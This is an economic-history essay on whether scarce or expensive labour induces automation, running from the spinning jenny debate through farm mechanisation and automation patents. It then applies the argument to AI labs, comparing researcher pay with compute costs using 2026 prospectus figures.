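In Allen's calculation, a spinner buys an expensive jenny and then uses it for only 33 days a year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, found this implausible, because a woman who could spin three times as fast would surely keep working and sell more yarn, or rent the jenny to a neighbour. They repeated the calculation with Allen's prices and wages, but kept her working time at 100 days a year and tripled her output. The return on a jenny rose to 139% in England and 54% in France. At that return, French spinners should have bought jennies too, so the difference in prices can't explain why they didn't.

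Their version has its own weakness, because it assumes the spinner can sell three times as much yarn at the old price. That is reasonable for the first woman in a village to own a jenny, but not once all her neighbours have one. It also still gives England a much higher return, as Allen (2011) pointed out in *The Spinning Jenny*.

Allen accepted that fixed working time was more realistic, but raised a different objection. Making yarn also involves cleaning the cotton, carding it (combing the fibres into a loose strand) and winding the finished yarn. In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) estimates that a pound of hand-spun yarn takes 2.07 days of work, only one of which is spinning. The jenny cuts that one day to a third and leaves the rest unchanged, so the total falls to 1.4 days. A woman who does every step herself therefore makes about 48% more yarn with a jenny, not 200% more. After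 counting the other steps, Allen again found that the jenny was profitable in England but not in France.

The table compares the three versions. The last row is a rough calculation from Allen's published figures. It assumes that the spinner does every step and sells her yarn for what the work would cost by hand.

| Assumption | Return in England | Return in France |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of yarn, fewer days of work | 38% | 2.5% |
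| Same days of work, three times the yarn | 139% | 54% |
| Same days of work, with carding and the other steps included | about 22% | a loss |

Relative prices made the jenny a better investment in England in every version of the calculation, but its return in France depended heavily on how quickly people could do the rest of the work. If someone other than the spinner did the carding, or a machine sped it up, a jenny could have been profitable at French wages. (Hargreaves had worked on carding before he worked on spinning.)

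In another paper, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese argue that a spinning jenny was profitable only if its owner could sell enough extra yarn to cover its price, and that for some time sales were large enough only in England. Their explanation still depends on relative prices as well as market size.

### Were English wages really high?

Allen's general claim that Britain was a high-wage economy relies largely on the pay of building workers, because their employers left good records. Stephenson (2018), in *Mistaken wages*, argues that the London day rates in these records are what contractors charged their customers, and that the contractors kept some of this money instead of paying it all out as wages. According to Allen's summary, Stephenson found that London's builders may have earned as much as 30% less than the usual figures.

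Allen replies that his figures for craftsmen match what Stephenson's better-paid craftsmen, the masters, actually received. He says that including the journeymen, who earned 15% less, would lower the craftsmen's average by only 8%, and he puts the equivalent correction for labourers at 17%. He adds that many builders were on piece rates and probably earned more than the day rate suggests. Stephenson accepts that piece rates matter, but not that they are enough to sustain the high-wage thesis.

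Even the largest correction would not remove the gap with France. Allen estimates that the wage relative to the cost of capital was up to two and a half times as high in eighteenth-century England as in France. He assumes that labour makes up half the cost of a machine, so lower wages would also make machines cheaper. If English wages were 30% lower and French wages stayed the same, England's ratio would therefore fall by only about 16% and would still be around twice France's.

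The jenny replaced the work of spinners, and builders' wages are poor evidence of what spinners earned. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) presents over 2,500 observations of spinners' pay between the 1570s and the 1810s, mostly from account books. Allen had assumed that in the mid-eighteenth century a good spinner working full time made a pound of yarn a day and earned 8 pence for it. Humphries and Schneider found that most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day, and that even the best rarely spun 4 pounds in a week. One of them, a Widow Watson who worked for an Essex clothier, delivered 63 pounds of yarn in 32 weeks. Allen's higher figures derive from pamphleteers and travellers, and in the new data such commentators reported pay about 50% higher than the pay recorded in account books.

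Allen replies that most of these women worked part time. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time, and 40% of 8 pence is 3.2 pence, which is close to what Humphries and Schneider found. He also objects that many of their records come from workhouses, charities and spinning schools, whose workers were there because they were poor or still learning.

*Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider's response to Allen, argues that many spinners were professionals who worked full days whenever they could get fibre. Allen had suggested in 2011 that spinners aimed for a certain level of consumption and stopped working when they reached it, which is hard to believe of people this poor. Allen calculates from an 1823 history of the cotton industry that a pound of cotton took 1.09 days to spin, while Humphries and Schneider get about 1.75 days from the same source. Thomas Jefferson's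 records of the enslaved women who spun for him point to an even slower pace, half a pound of cotton a day.

Allen's case could hold even if Humphries and Schneider are right about pay, because the return on a jenny in his formula also depends on how much the spinner worked. Suppose a full day's spinning paid 3.5 pence instead of 6.25. If the spinner worked 100 full days a year, the return in his original calculation would fall from 38% to about 12%, too low to justify buying a jenny. If she worked 250 full days, as a professional might, the return would be about 59%, because the jenny would save far more labour.

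Humphries and Schneider make a better objection using piece rates instead of daily wages. Merchants paid spinners by the pound, so a merchant who offered 8 pence a pound paid the same whether the spinner took one day or two. If expensive spinning led people to invent the jenny, the price of spinning a pound of yarn should have risen beforehand. Humphries and Schneider collected 2,187 piece rates and found no such rise around 1760. When merchants needed more yarn, they sent fibre to more distant villages or to workhouses, or imported yarn from Ireland, where labour was cheaper.

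This is strong evidence against Allen's explanation of the timing. His own series for spinners' pay is flat from 1750 to 1779, now that he has dropped an earlier figure that showed pay rising to 12 pence a day in 1770–74. Even that peak came several years after Hargreaves built the jenny.

Allen's explanation of where mechanization happened is easier to defend, because it requires only that spinning was expensive in England compared with France, whether or not it had become more expensive since 1700. But nobody has yet compared the two countries using actual payments. Allen's figure for the French wage comes from the English traveller Arthur Young, one of the commentators whose reports Humphries and Schneider distrust.

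If spinning was cheap, inventors must have had a motive other than saving on expensive labour. Humphries and Schneider suggest that they wanted more consistent yarn, or machines that would let employers make better use of women and children, whose labour was cheap. Allen thinks the second idea fits the power loom, which let employers replace well-paid male weavers with women. It doesn't fit the jenny, because women worked both the spinning wheel and the jenny, and their low pay only reduced the benefit of saving their time.

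### Skill and knowledge

The historian Joel Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to knowledge rather than prices. In the eighteenth century, manufacturers, engineers and scientists began to publish descriptions of technical processes and discuss them in learned societies, a movement Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. On this view, relative prices may influence which problems inventors work on, but don't give inventors the ability to solve them.

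Hargreaves doesn't fit Mokyr's theory well, since he couldn't read, belonged to no learned society and used no science. Allen emphasizes this, though he concedes that one exception doesn't refute the theory. The steam engine fits much better, because it depended on the seventeenth-century discovery that the atmosphere has weight. Even with very cheap coal, nobody would have built the engine without that knowledge.

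In *Precocious Albion* (2014), Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda explain Britain's high wages differently. They argue that British workers were better fed and stronger than French ones, and that Britain had more skilled mechanics, thanks partly to its apprenticeships. In their view, British employers paid more because they got more work for their money. If a British worker costs 40% more per day than a French worker and produces 40% more, the labour cost per unit of output is the same.

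Both sides use some of the same evidence. Allen points out that English men were among the tallest in the world, at about 170 centimetres, and that English labourers ate white bread while poorer Europeans couldn't afford it. He takes this as proof that wages were high. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda see a well-nourished workforce that was productive enough to justify its high wages. The facts fit both readings, and higher pay may also have made workers more productive by improving their diets.

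If workers' quality explains the high wages, it may also explain the adoption of machines, and the two could have occurred together without one causing the other. A stronger and more skilled spinner gets more yarn out of a jenny, so the buyer recovers the cost of the machine sooner. Skilled mechanics also build machines more cheaply and keep them running, and the low English price of jennies accounted for much of the difference in Allen's calculation.

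Nicholas Crafts reviewed Allen's and Mokyr's books together in 2011. He found both explanations promising but in need of better evidence, and he suggested that they might prove complementary. This still seems right. Later research on wages has weakened Allen's account of when the jenny appeared, but it hasn't shown that prices were irrelevant to who used it.

### Applying the argument to AI labs

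Much of this debate arose because the best wage records were for builders, not spinners. Builders' pay can show that a country was rich, but a spinner deciding whether to buy a jenny would compare its price with the value of her own time. For an AI lab, the relevant wage is that of the people whose tasks an agent can take over, who may not be its star researchers.

Daily pay can also mislead when workers differ in how much they get done, which is why the piece-rate evidence was so damaging to Allen's account of the timing. If one lab pays its researchers twice as much as another and they produce twice as much, it has no more reason to replace them with agents.

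Allen calculates whether it was worth buying a jenny that already existed. An inventor also has to collect part of the savings, and Hargreaves couldn't, because he had sold jennies before he patented the design and his lawyer told him that he would lose in court. The French government paid for an automatic loom and a steam-powered vehicle that were not worth using at French prices, so people sometimes invent machines even when wages give them no reason to. The money an AI lab saves by using an agent can therefore explain the lab's decision to use it, but not anyone's decision to build it.

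## What happens to automation when labour suddenly becomes scarce?

England and France differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much wages explain their different use of machines. Economists have also followed prices and technology within one country over time. In a 1970 article, *Factor Prices and Technical Change in Agricultural Development*, Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan compared farming in the United States and Japan between 1880 and 1960. American farmers, with plenty of land and few workers, bought machines that let each worker farm more land. Japanese farmers, with little land and many workers, used more fertilizer and planted rice that responded well to it. In both countries, farmers' use of land, labour, machinery and fertilizer changed largely as relative prices would predict. Hayami and Ruttan thought the changes were too big to have been possible with existing methods,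 so they concluded that prices had guided invention.

In *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture* (1993), Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode re-examined the American evidence using state and regional figures instead of national averages, and found much weaker support for the price explanation. For several decades before the First World War, land became more expensive relative to labour, which should have led farmers to save land, but they kept buying labour-saving machines. Farming was also moving west, where farms were larger, so the national average of land per worker could rise even if no individual farmer responded to prices.

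Other economists have looked for events that made labour scarce in some places but not in others, for reasons unrelated to machines. These shortages are much closer to an experiment than a long trend is, although they were not randomly assigned.

### The Mississippi flood

In the spring of 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters in the flooded area grew cotton with the cheap labour of Black workers and tenants. The Red Cross housed many of these workers in camps that local planters controlled, where guards forced people to work and beat those who tried to leave. Many families then moved away for good.

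*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 cotton-growing counties from 1900 to 1970 and compares flooded counties with others in the same state. Before the flood, the Black share of the population had been changing similarly in both groups. Between 1920 and 1930 it fell by 14% in the flooded counties relative to the others, and the gap lasted until 1970. Planters had replaced the farm machinery they lost in the flood by 1930. By 1940 the flooded counties had substantially more machinery than the others, and this difference kept growing.

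After the flood, planters first replaced the mules and horses that had drowned, and used fewer of them only decades later. This makes it less likely that the flood led to mechanization in some way other than making labour scarce, for example by destroying old equipment that planters then replaced with something better. Counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood in 1927, saw little comparable change.

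Tractors could already cut the labour needed for planting and cultivating cotton by about 30%, but southern planters had hardly used them. Mechanization did not make the planters better off. Land values in the flooded counties did not rise, and planters had done everything they could to keep their workers. They bought machines because the labour arrangement they preferred was no longer available.

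### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, the United States let Mexican men, known as braceros, come for seasonal farm work. The government then ended the programme, hoping that American farm workers would get more jobs and better pay. The change shut out almost half a million workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how heavily their farms had depended on braceros. They found that the end of the bracero programme had no detectable effect on the farm labour market. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the evidence rules out the wage rise that theory predicts if farmers can't change their technology. Farmers seem to have switched to different crops and to methods that needed less labour. The best-known case is the tomato harvester, which engineers at the University of California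 had developed before the programme ended. Within a few years it was picking nearly all of California's processing tomatoes.

This makes induced automation hard to detect from wages alone. If employers can replace missing workers with machines quickly enough, wages barely rise. Wages would also stay flat if growers found other workers, so showing automation also requires evidence about the machines. Similarly, flat pay at an AI lab wouldn't show that its shortage of researchers had ended.

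### Press gangs and threshing machines

In *Fighting for Growth*, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022) use Britain's wars against France between 1793 and 1815 to test Robert Allen's view that expensive labour led Britain to mechanize. They measure labour scarcity by counting men absent on military service instead of relying on wages. At their peak, the British army and navy held between 10% and 14% of the country's adult men. Threshing, which separates grain from stalks, took up about half of all work on English farms from November to March, and threshing machines made a worker about five times as productive.

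Local newspapers advertised farms for sale or rent and often listed the machinery that came with them. From these advertisements and government surveys, Voth and colleagues located 3,878 machines that saved labour, such as threshers and reapers, and 997 that did not, such as turnip cutters, which let farmers prepare animal feed that nobody had prepared before. They then used military records to work out where soldiers and sailors came from, and divided England and Wales into about 2,600 areas of equal size.

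Comparing places where the navy recruited heavily with places where it didn't could mislead, because the navy preferred to look for men in trading towns, where farmers had less use for threshers. Voth and colleagues therefore used the depth of the sea, which affected recruitment but had nothing to do with farming. A large warship had to anchor in about 15 metres of water and send small boats ashore, often to seize men by force. Among places equally close to the coast, the navy therefore took more men from those near deep water.

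Smithdon and Clackclose, two areas of Norfolk, illustrate the method. Each had about 1,000 people, with a little over 40% of workers in farming. Smithdon was 2.4 kilometres from deep water, and Clackclose was 39 kilometres from it. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and Smithdon ended up with 14 labour-saving machines, compared with 7 in Clackclose.

Across all coastal areas, an increase of one standard deviation in naval recruitment raised the number of labour-saving machines by between 0.57 and 0.92 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on other machines, so coastal farmers weren't just buying more equipment of every kind. The simple comparison for the whole country, which also covers the army, gives an increase of only 0.2 standard deviations. Voth and colleagues attribute much of the difference to incomplete records. They have crew lists for about a third of the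 navy's ships, and a usable birthplace for about a third of the men on those ships. That explanation is plausible, but the gap is large enough that the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The link between recruitment and machines was much stronger in places that had trained at least two mechanics, such as wheelwrights or watchmakers, before the wars. This suggests that economists who credit Britain's wages and those who credit its skills may both be right. The claims are a little more cautious in a 2026 version of the paper, where the evidence "suggests" that shortages caused the adoption of machines and the effect "appears" larger where mechanics were plentiful.

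Labour shortages don't always have this effect. Franck's *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation* studies the cholera epidemics of 1832, 1849 and 1854 in France, which killed far more people in some areas than in others. Where more people died, farmers adopted more new technology in the short run, but industrial firms adopted less. Franck's explanation is that the shortage led people to acquire more skills. The contrast also fits Acemoglu's condition that scarce labour encourages new technology only when the technology makes an extra worker less useful.

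### From buying machines to inventing them

Andrew Meikle had invented the threshing machine before the wars began, so farmers who lost their workers only had to buy one. But using the machines also seems to have led people to improve them. Voth and colleagues collected results for 306 threshing machines that competed at agricultural shows between 1841 and 1872. Machines from counties that had adopted more threshers during and after the wars were more productive. The men had come home decades earlier, so a temporary labour shortage may have had a lasting effect on technology.

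The end of the Bracero programme offers a more direct test of invention. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) searched the text of patents to match them to crops, then compared crops that had relied heavily on braceros with crops that had not. After 1964, patents rose sharply for the crops that lost the most workers. The increase was larger for technology related to labour-intensive tasks, as one would expect if inventors were trying to replace the missing workers. Even so, changes in farm values imply that farm owners lost from the programme's end and that the new inventions didn't make up for the workers they could no longer hire.

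In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) study a slower labour shortage, caused by an ageing population. Ageing leaves factories with fewer middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in production. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots and patented more automation technology. Areas of the United States that aged faster had more businesses and other activity related to robots. Countries differ in many other ways, but reverse causation is unlikely, because the number of middle-aged people today depends mostly on how many babies were born decades ago.

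### Low-skill and high-skill wages have opposite effects

The most detailed evidence on invention comes from *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), which follows 3,236 firms that patented automation machinery between 1997 and 2011. A firm that makes factory robots can earn more from a better robot when its customers' workers are expensive. Two German firms may therefore face different incentives if one sells mostly in France and the other mostly in the United States. Hémous and colleagues estimated where each firm's customers were from the countries where it had patented its earlier inventions. They then calculated the average wages those customers paid, using data from 41 countries.

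The estimates separate low-skill workers, who have not finished high school, from high-skill workers, who have at least a college degree. The table shows the estimated change in a firm's automation patents two years after its customers' wages rise by 1%. The ranges cover versions with different economic controls, and the last column adds the low-skill and high-skill effects within each version.

| Wages compared | Low-skill wages rise 1% | High-skill wages rise 1% | Both rise 1% |
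|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | +2.7% to +3.6% | −1.6% to −2.6% | +0.1% to +2.1% |
| All customers, adjusted for events in the firm's home country | +2.2% to +3.6% | −1.9% to −2.8% | −0.6% to +1.8% |
| Foreign customers only, with the same adjustment | +4.2% to +5.3% | −2.9% to −4.5% | −0.3% to +2.4% |

Firms invent more automation when low-skill workers become more expensive, and less when high-skill workers do. If both groups' wages rise together, the effects largely cancel. *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the research, briefly gives the usual explanation, which is that factories need highly qualified people to install and operate automated machinery, so automation costs more when those people do.

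The high-skill result is less certain than the low-skill one. Hémous and colleagues randomly reassigned wage histories among countries to check how often chance alone would produce effects this large. In this test, the low-skill effect misses the loosest usual standard of statistical significance in one of the nine versions, and the high-skill effect misses it in three.

Some other results support a causal reading, at least for low-skill wages. The same firms' patents for machinery that doesn't automate anything barely respond to wages. Firms also patented more automation when governments raised minimum wages in the places where they sold. Earlier research on factories gives similar numbers. Hémous and colleagues calculate that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, a 1% rise in blue-collar workers' relative wages goes with 3.9% more robot adoption but only 1.5% more invention. They warn that these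 conversions are rough.

Their other test is harder to interpret. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms cut unemployment benefits and made low-skill labour cheaper. Foreign firms that sold a lot in Germany should then have had less reason to develop automation technology. Compared with a firm that had no German business, a firm with a tenth of its market there had a 27% smaller increase in automation patents between 2005 and 2010. The effect is in the expected direction but looks far too big. German low-skill wages fell by about 12% relative to high-skill wages, so the average relative wage across that firm's markets fell by only about 1.2%. With the elasticity of 2.5 that Hémous and colleagues use, its automation patents should have fallen by about 3%. They compare the 27% with a predicted fall of 31%, but that prediction is for a firm that sold only in Germany. Either the reforms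 discouraged automation in ways that wages don't capture, or the estimate is too imprecise to be a good guide to the size of the effect.

Hospitals provide some evidence from outside factories and farms. In 1983 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly, began to pay hospitals a fixed price per patient for wages and other running costs, but continued to reimburse their spending on equipment. This made labour more expensive for hospitals relative to equipment. Acemoglu and Amy Finkelstein found in 2008 that the hospitals most dependent on Medicare responded by using more equipment per worker and adopting more new medical technology. Their staff also became more skilled on average, so here too machines seem to have replaced less skilled workers but required skilled ones.

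### From farmhands to AI researchers

Raising AI researchers' pay should make automating their work more attractive, even though almost all of them count as high-skill workers and the table links higher high-skill wages to less automation. Higher pay for factory engineers discourages automation because they run the machines that replace other people, whereas automated AI research would replace the researchers' own work. Hémous and colleagues did not test this case, and they suggest that future research examine how far rising high-skill wages explain technologies such as AI.

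Coding agents save AI researchers time, but researchers also train the agents and check their work, so higher pay for researchers makes an agent both more valuable and more expensive. Which effect is larger depends on how much human work the agent saves compared with how much it needs. If an agent saves a researcher ten hours and takes one hour to check, it becomes more attractive when pay rises, but if checking takes eleven hours, it becomes less attractive.

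Some features of AI labs make a response to scarcity more likely than it was on farms. The flood and the wars had a large effect on adoption partly because tractors and threshers were already on the market, and usable AI agents already exist. British farmers responded most strongly where mechanics were plentiful, and labs have plenty of the skills needed to use new technology. Hémous and colleagues find that firms invent more automation when inventors around them have already produced a lot of it, and methods spread quickly between competing AI labs.

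However, British farm labourers and mechanics were different people, so a village could lose its labourers and still have someone to repair the thresher. In an AI lab, the same researchers do the research and automate it, so a shortage of researchers also slows automation.

The cause of the shortage also matters. The flood and the navy's seizure of workers made labour scarce without improving threshers or tractors, but researchers' pay has risen in the same boom that made agents better. Hémous and colleagues add several controls to rule out booms of this kind among machine makers' customers, but this would be hard to do for a handful of labs in a single boom.

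Robot makers and AI labs also differ in the size of their market. A firm that makes industrial robots can sell them to factories worldwide, so a small change in wages affects a great many possible sales. Suppose the leading labs together employ 5,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and agents could take over a tenth of their work. That would save $500 million a year, and a 10% rise in pay would add only $50 million to the saving. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 alone are about a thousand times that extra amount. Selling the same agents to other companies may be worth far more, but the sales depend on what those companies pay their workers.

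The elasticities themselves don't carry over to AI labs. After Hémous and colleagues remove differences between firms and industry-wide trends, the low-skill wages in their data typically vary by only about 3%. Extrapolating their estimates to a doubling of researchers' pay would imply between 4 and 32 times as many automation patents, which isn't credible. Farmhands and machine operators are also largely interchangeable, so one machine could replace many of them, whereas a lab may pay a few researchers so much because nobody else can do their work.

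Even if scarcity leads labs to automate more, they may not make faster progress. Southern planters and the farmers who lost their braceros both turned to machines, but would rather have kept their workers. A lab that automates because it can't hire may likewise get less research done, at least for a while, than if it had found the researchers it wanted.

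## What do AI labs pay for researchers and for compute?

Outsiders could only guess what a leading AI lab spends on people and chips until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026. A company must publish this prospectus before it offers shares to the American public. An amendment a week later added results up to the end of September. These figures make it easier to distinguish prices from spending, which matters because compute can be cheap by the hour and still be a lab's largest expense.

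### What a researcher costs

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The company's profit figures give a rough estimate of their stock pay. Its adjusted profit, which excludes stock pay and non-cash gifts to charity, was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 15% of revenue. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $0.6 billion, so they came to about $3.1 billion. About $2 billion of that was for matching donations, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Stock pay was therefore at most about $1.1 billion, or $210,000 per employee for the quarter. At that rate, the average employee gets up to $830,000 a year in shares on top of a salary.

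This average includes lawyers and sales staff, and researchers probably receive more. It also counts shares at their value when the company grants them, so it leaves out any later gains. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, so an employee's shares became worth roughly four times as much in eight months, even after allowing for the new shares the company sold. That gain costs Anthropic nothing, but a rival that wants to hire the employee may have to match any part of it the employee would lose by leaving.

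Base salaries are easier to find, because American employers have to state them when they sponsor a foreign worker's visa. In filings from early 2025, Business Insider found average salaries of about $292,000 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and about $388,000 for 14 at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. So the imaginary lab's $1 million a year per researcher is reasonable for a leading lab, and may be low for OpenAI.

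The best-known offers are far larger. While building a new research team in the summer of 2025, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, The New York Times reported. He declined, then accepted when Meta doubled the offer. The Wall Street Journal reported that an offer to another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called that account inaccurate. Large sums also reached many ordinary staff at once. In February 2026, Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares.

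Typical researcher pay still matters more to the incentive to automate than these offers do, just as spinners' wages mattered more than builders' wages in the debate about the spinning jenny.

### What one more researcher costs

Even typical pay can understate what a lab spends to get an extra researcher. If the lab has to raise pay to attract another person, and its existing staff then get the same raise, the new hire costs more than their own pay. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of willing researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. With pay w and L researchers, the total pay bill is w · L, and the cost of adding one more is:

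marginal cost = w + L · (dw/dL) = w · (1 + 1/e)

At e = 1, the marginal cost is twice the wage. The imaginary lab has 100 researchers at $1 million each. To increase its staff by 1%, or one researcher, it has to raise everyone's pay by 1%, to $1.01 million. It then pays 101 people a total of $102.01 million. The new researcher earns $1.01 million but adds $2.01 million to the lab's total pay.

| Elasticity of supply | Cost of one more researcher at a wage of $1 million |
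|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3 million |
| 1 | $2 million |
| 2 | $1.5 million |
| 5 | $1.2 million |

An agent that lets this lab avoid a hire therefore saves it $2 million, not $1 million. The saving is smaller when an agent replaces a current employee, because the lab probably can't cut everyone else's pay afterwards.

A lab can try to avoid the extra cost by paying only the newcomer more, and Meta's offers look like an attempt to do that. The pay gap is hard to maintain because colleagues find out about it and competitors make them offers. In August 2025, after Meta had hired several of OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI gave special bonuses, some in the millions of dollars, to about 1,000 research and engineering staff, according to The Verge. The bonuses raised OpenAI's cost of keeping its existing researchers without adding any new ones.

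The classic evidence that researchers are in inelastic supply comes from Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which used survey data on American scientists' pay. When the federal government spent more on research, much of the extra money went into higher pay for existing scientists, because most research spending is pay and new scientists take years to train. The effect was especially strong in defence-related fields, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the spending bought might be 30% to 50% too high. Private firms that received no federal money also had to pay their scientists more.

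AI labs are in a similar position when they all try to expand at once. A single lab can hire quickly from the others, so the supply of researchers to that lab may be fairly elastic, but the labs as a group can't grow that way. Over a few years, the supply to the whole group should be more elastic than in Goolsbee's data, since labs hire physicists, mathematicians and programmers who can learn the work without another degree. Nobody has a good estimate of e for AI researchers, so the elasticity of 1 is only illustrative.

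### What compute costs

In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI compared 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of operations per second a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. The price of a given amount of calculation therefore fell by about 24% a year, or 94% in a decade, while researchers' pay saw no comparable fall.

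Rental prices show what a lab pays today. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that Nvidia's H800, a version of the widely used H100 chip made for the Chinese market, rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour in 2024 and 2025. Renting one chip all year at those rates costs $13,000 to $26,000, so a researcher at $1 million costs about as much as renting 40 to 75 chips for a year.

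The amount of computation a lab gets from an hour of chip rental varies, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, for other chips or for someone to fix a failed job. Denain and Wu assume that large training runs use 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical capacity, and say that experiments tend to use less. If an experiment uses 10% and a final training run uses 35%, each useful operation in the experiment costs 3.5 times as much at the same rental price.

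Rents also rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Amazon raised the price of its reserved blocks of newer H200 chips by about 15% in January. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute bill grew faster than its revenue. Sacra reports that the company blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than its usual supply. That $5 billion was more than the increase in the whole bill from the previous quarter, which was about $4.3 billion.

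Rents can move this much because the stock of chips is nearly fixed in the short run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its yearly running costs at $0.9 billion. Once the data centre is built, its owner will rent out the chips for almost any price above the running costs. When demand jumps, owners can't add more chips for months or years, so renters bid against each other. The computing power that manufacturers sell each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarized a rough estimate that the supply of tokens (the units of text that models process) was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

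The formula for the cost of another researcher also applies to chips, but the effect is smaller. Researchers a lab already employs can ask for a raise when market pay rises. A lab that rents enough chips to push up the price pays more for the new ones, but long contracts, such as five-year leases, protect the price of those it already has.

### Why a chip can be worth more than its rent

A lab that can't get all the chips it wants values an extra chip at more than the market price. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how far this shadow price exceeds the market price. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Its revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, or more than $5 for each dollar spent on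 compute to serve customers.

That figure is an average, and the next dollar of compute would bring in less. Anthropic's best customers already have what they need, the cloud companies that resell its models keep a share of the revenue, and revenue would soon fall if the company stopped improving its models. But if an extra dollar of compute brought in half the average, each dollar of compute that Anthropic used for an experiment would cost it over $2.50 in lost sales, regardless of what the chips rent for.

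When a lab can get more chips by paying extra, the higher rent sets a ceiling on the shadow price, because the lab keeps renting chips until one more is worth no more than that rent. Anthropic's short-term purchases suggest that it could get at least some chips this way in the third quarter of 2026, and that it valued them at more than the usual price. If no supplier has chips at any price, there is no ceiling.

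Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading labs, using Anthropic as the example. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

Long contracts can also make the rent on a chip differ from the cost of using it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its largest compute deals by value. It has to pay for those chips even if they sit idle, so running an experiment on one adds almost nothing to the bill. The experiment's main cost is the opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else could have run on the chip. If demand for AI fell sharply, that cost would be close to zero, and the company would have a strong incentive to run agents on its idle chips.

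### Where the money goes

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), it nearly quadrupled from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. It was $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, or $1.9 million per employee, about nine times the most the average employee could have received in shares.

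Chip prices account for little of this growth in spending. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and estimates that OpenAI's triples each year. If the price of computation kept falling by 24% a year, a lab that quadrupled its spending every year would buy more than five times as much compute as the year before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the cost of compute was falling steeply while total spending was still rising.

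The ratio of compute spending to revenue also doesn't measure the price of compute, because it changes with sales. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, as Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*, a newsletter issue about the filing. The ratio fell because sales grew much faster than the compute bill, not because compute became 80% cheaper. In the third quarter, the compute bill grew faster than sales, and the ratio rose to 58 cents.

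*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the amended prospectus lists about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year of September 30, compared with current spending of about $40 billion a year.

To compare researchers with compute, we need to leave out the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI has done this for Anthropic, using press reports from late 2025, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, using the documents they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last row of the table is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

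| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included in staff | 27% | 15% |
| Research compute as a share of research compute plus staff | at least 59% | 75% | 72% |

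Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff pay from its other costs, so the true share of compute in the first column must be higher. The staff figures for all three companies also include people who don't do research, which lowers the listed shares further. Epoch AI's two compute figures for Anthropic add up to $6.8 billion, which is reasonably close to the figure of about $7.4 billion implied by the quarterly results in the prospectus for the same year.

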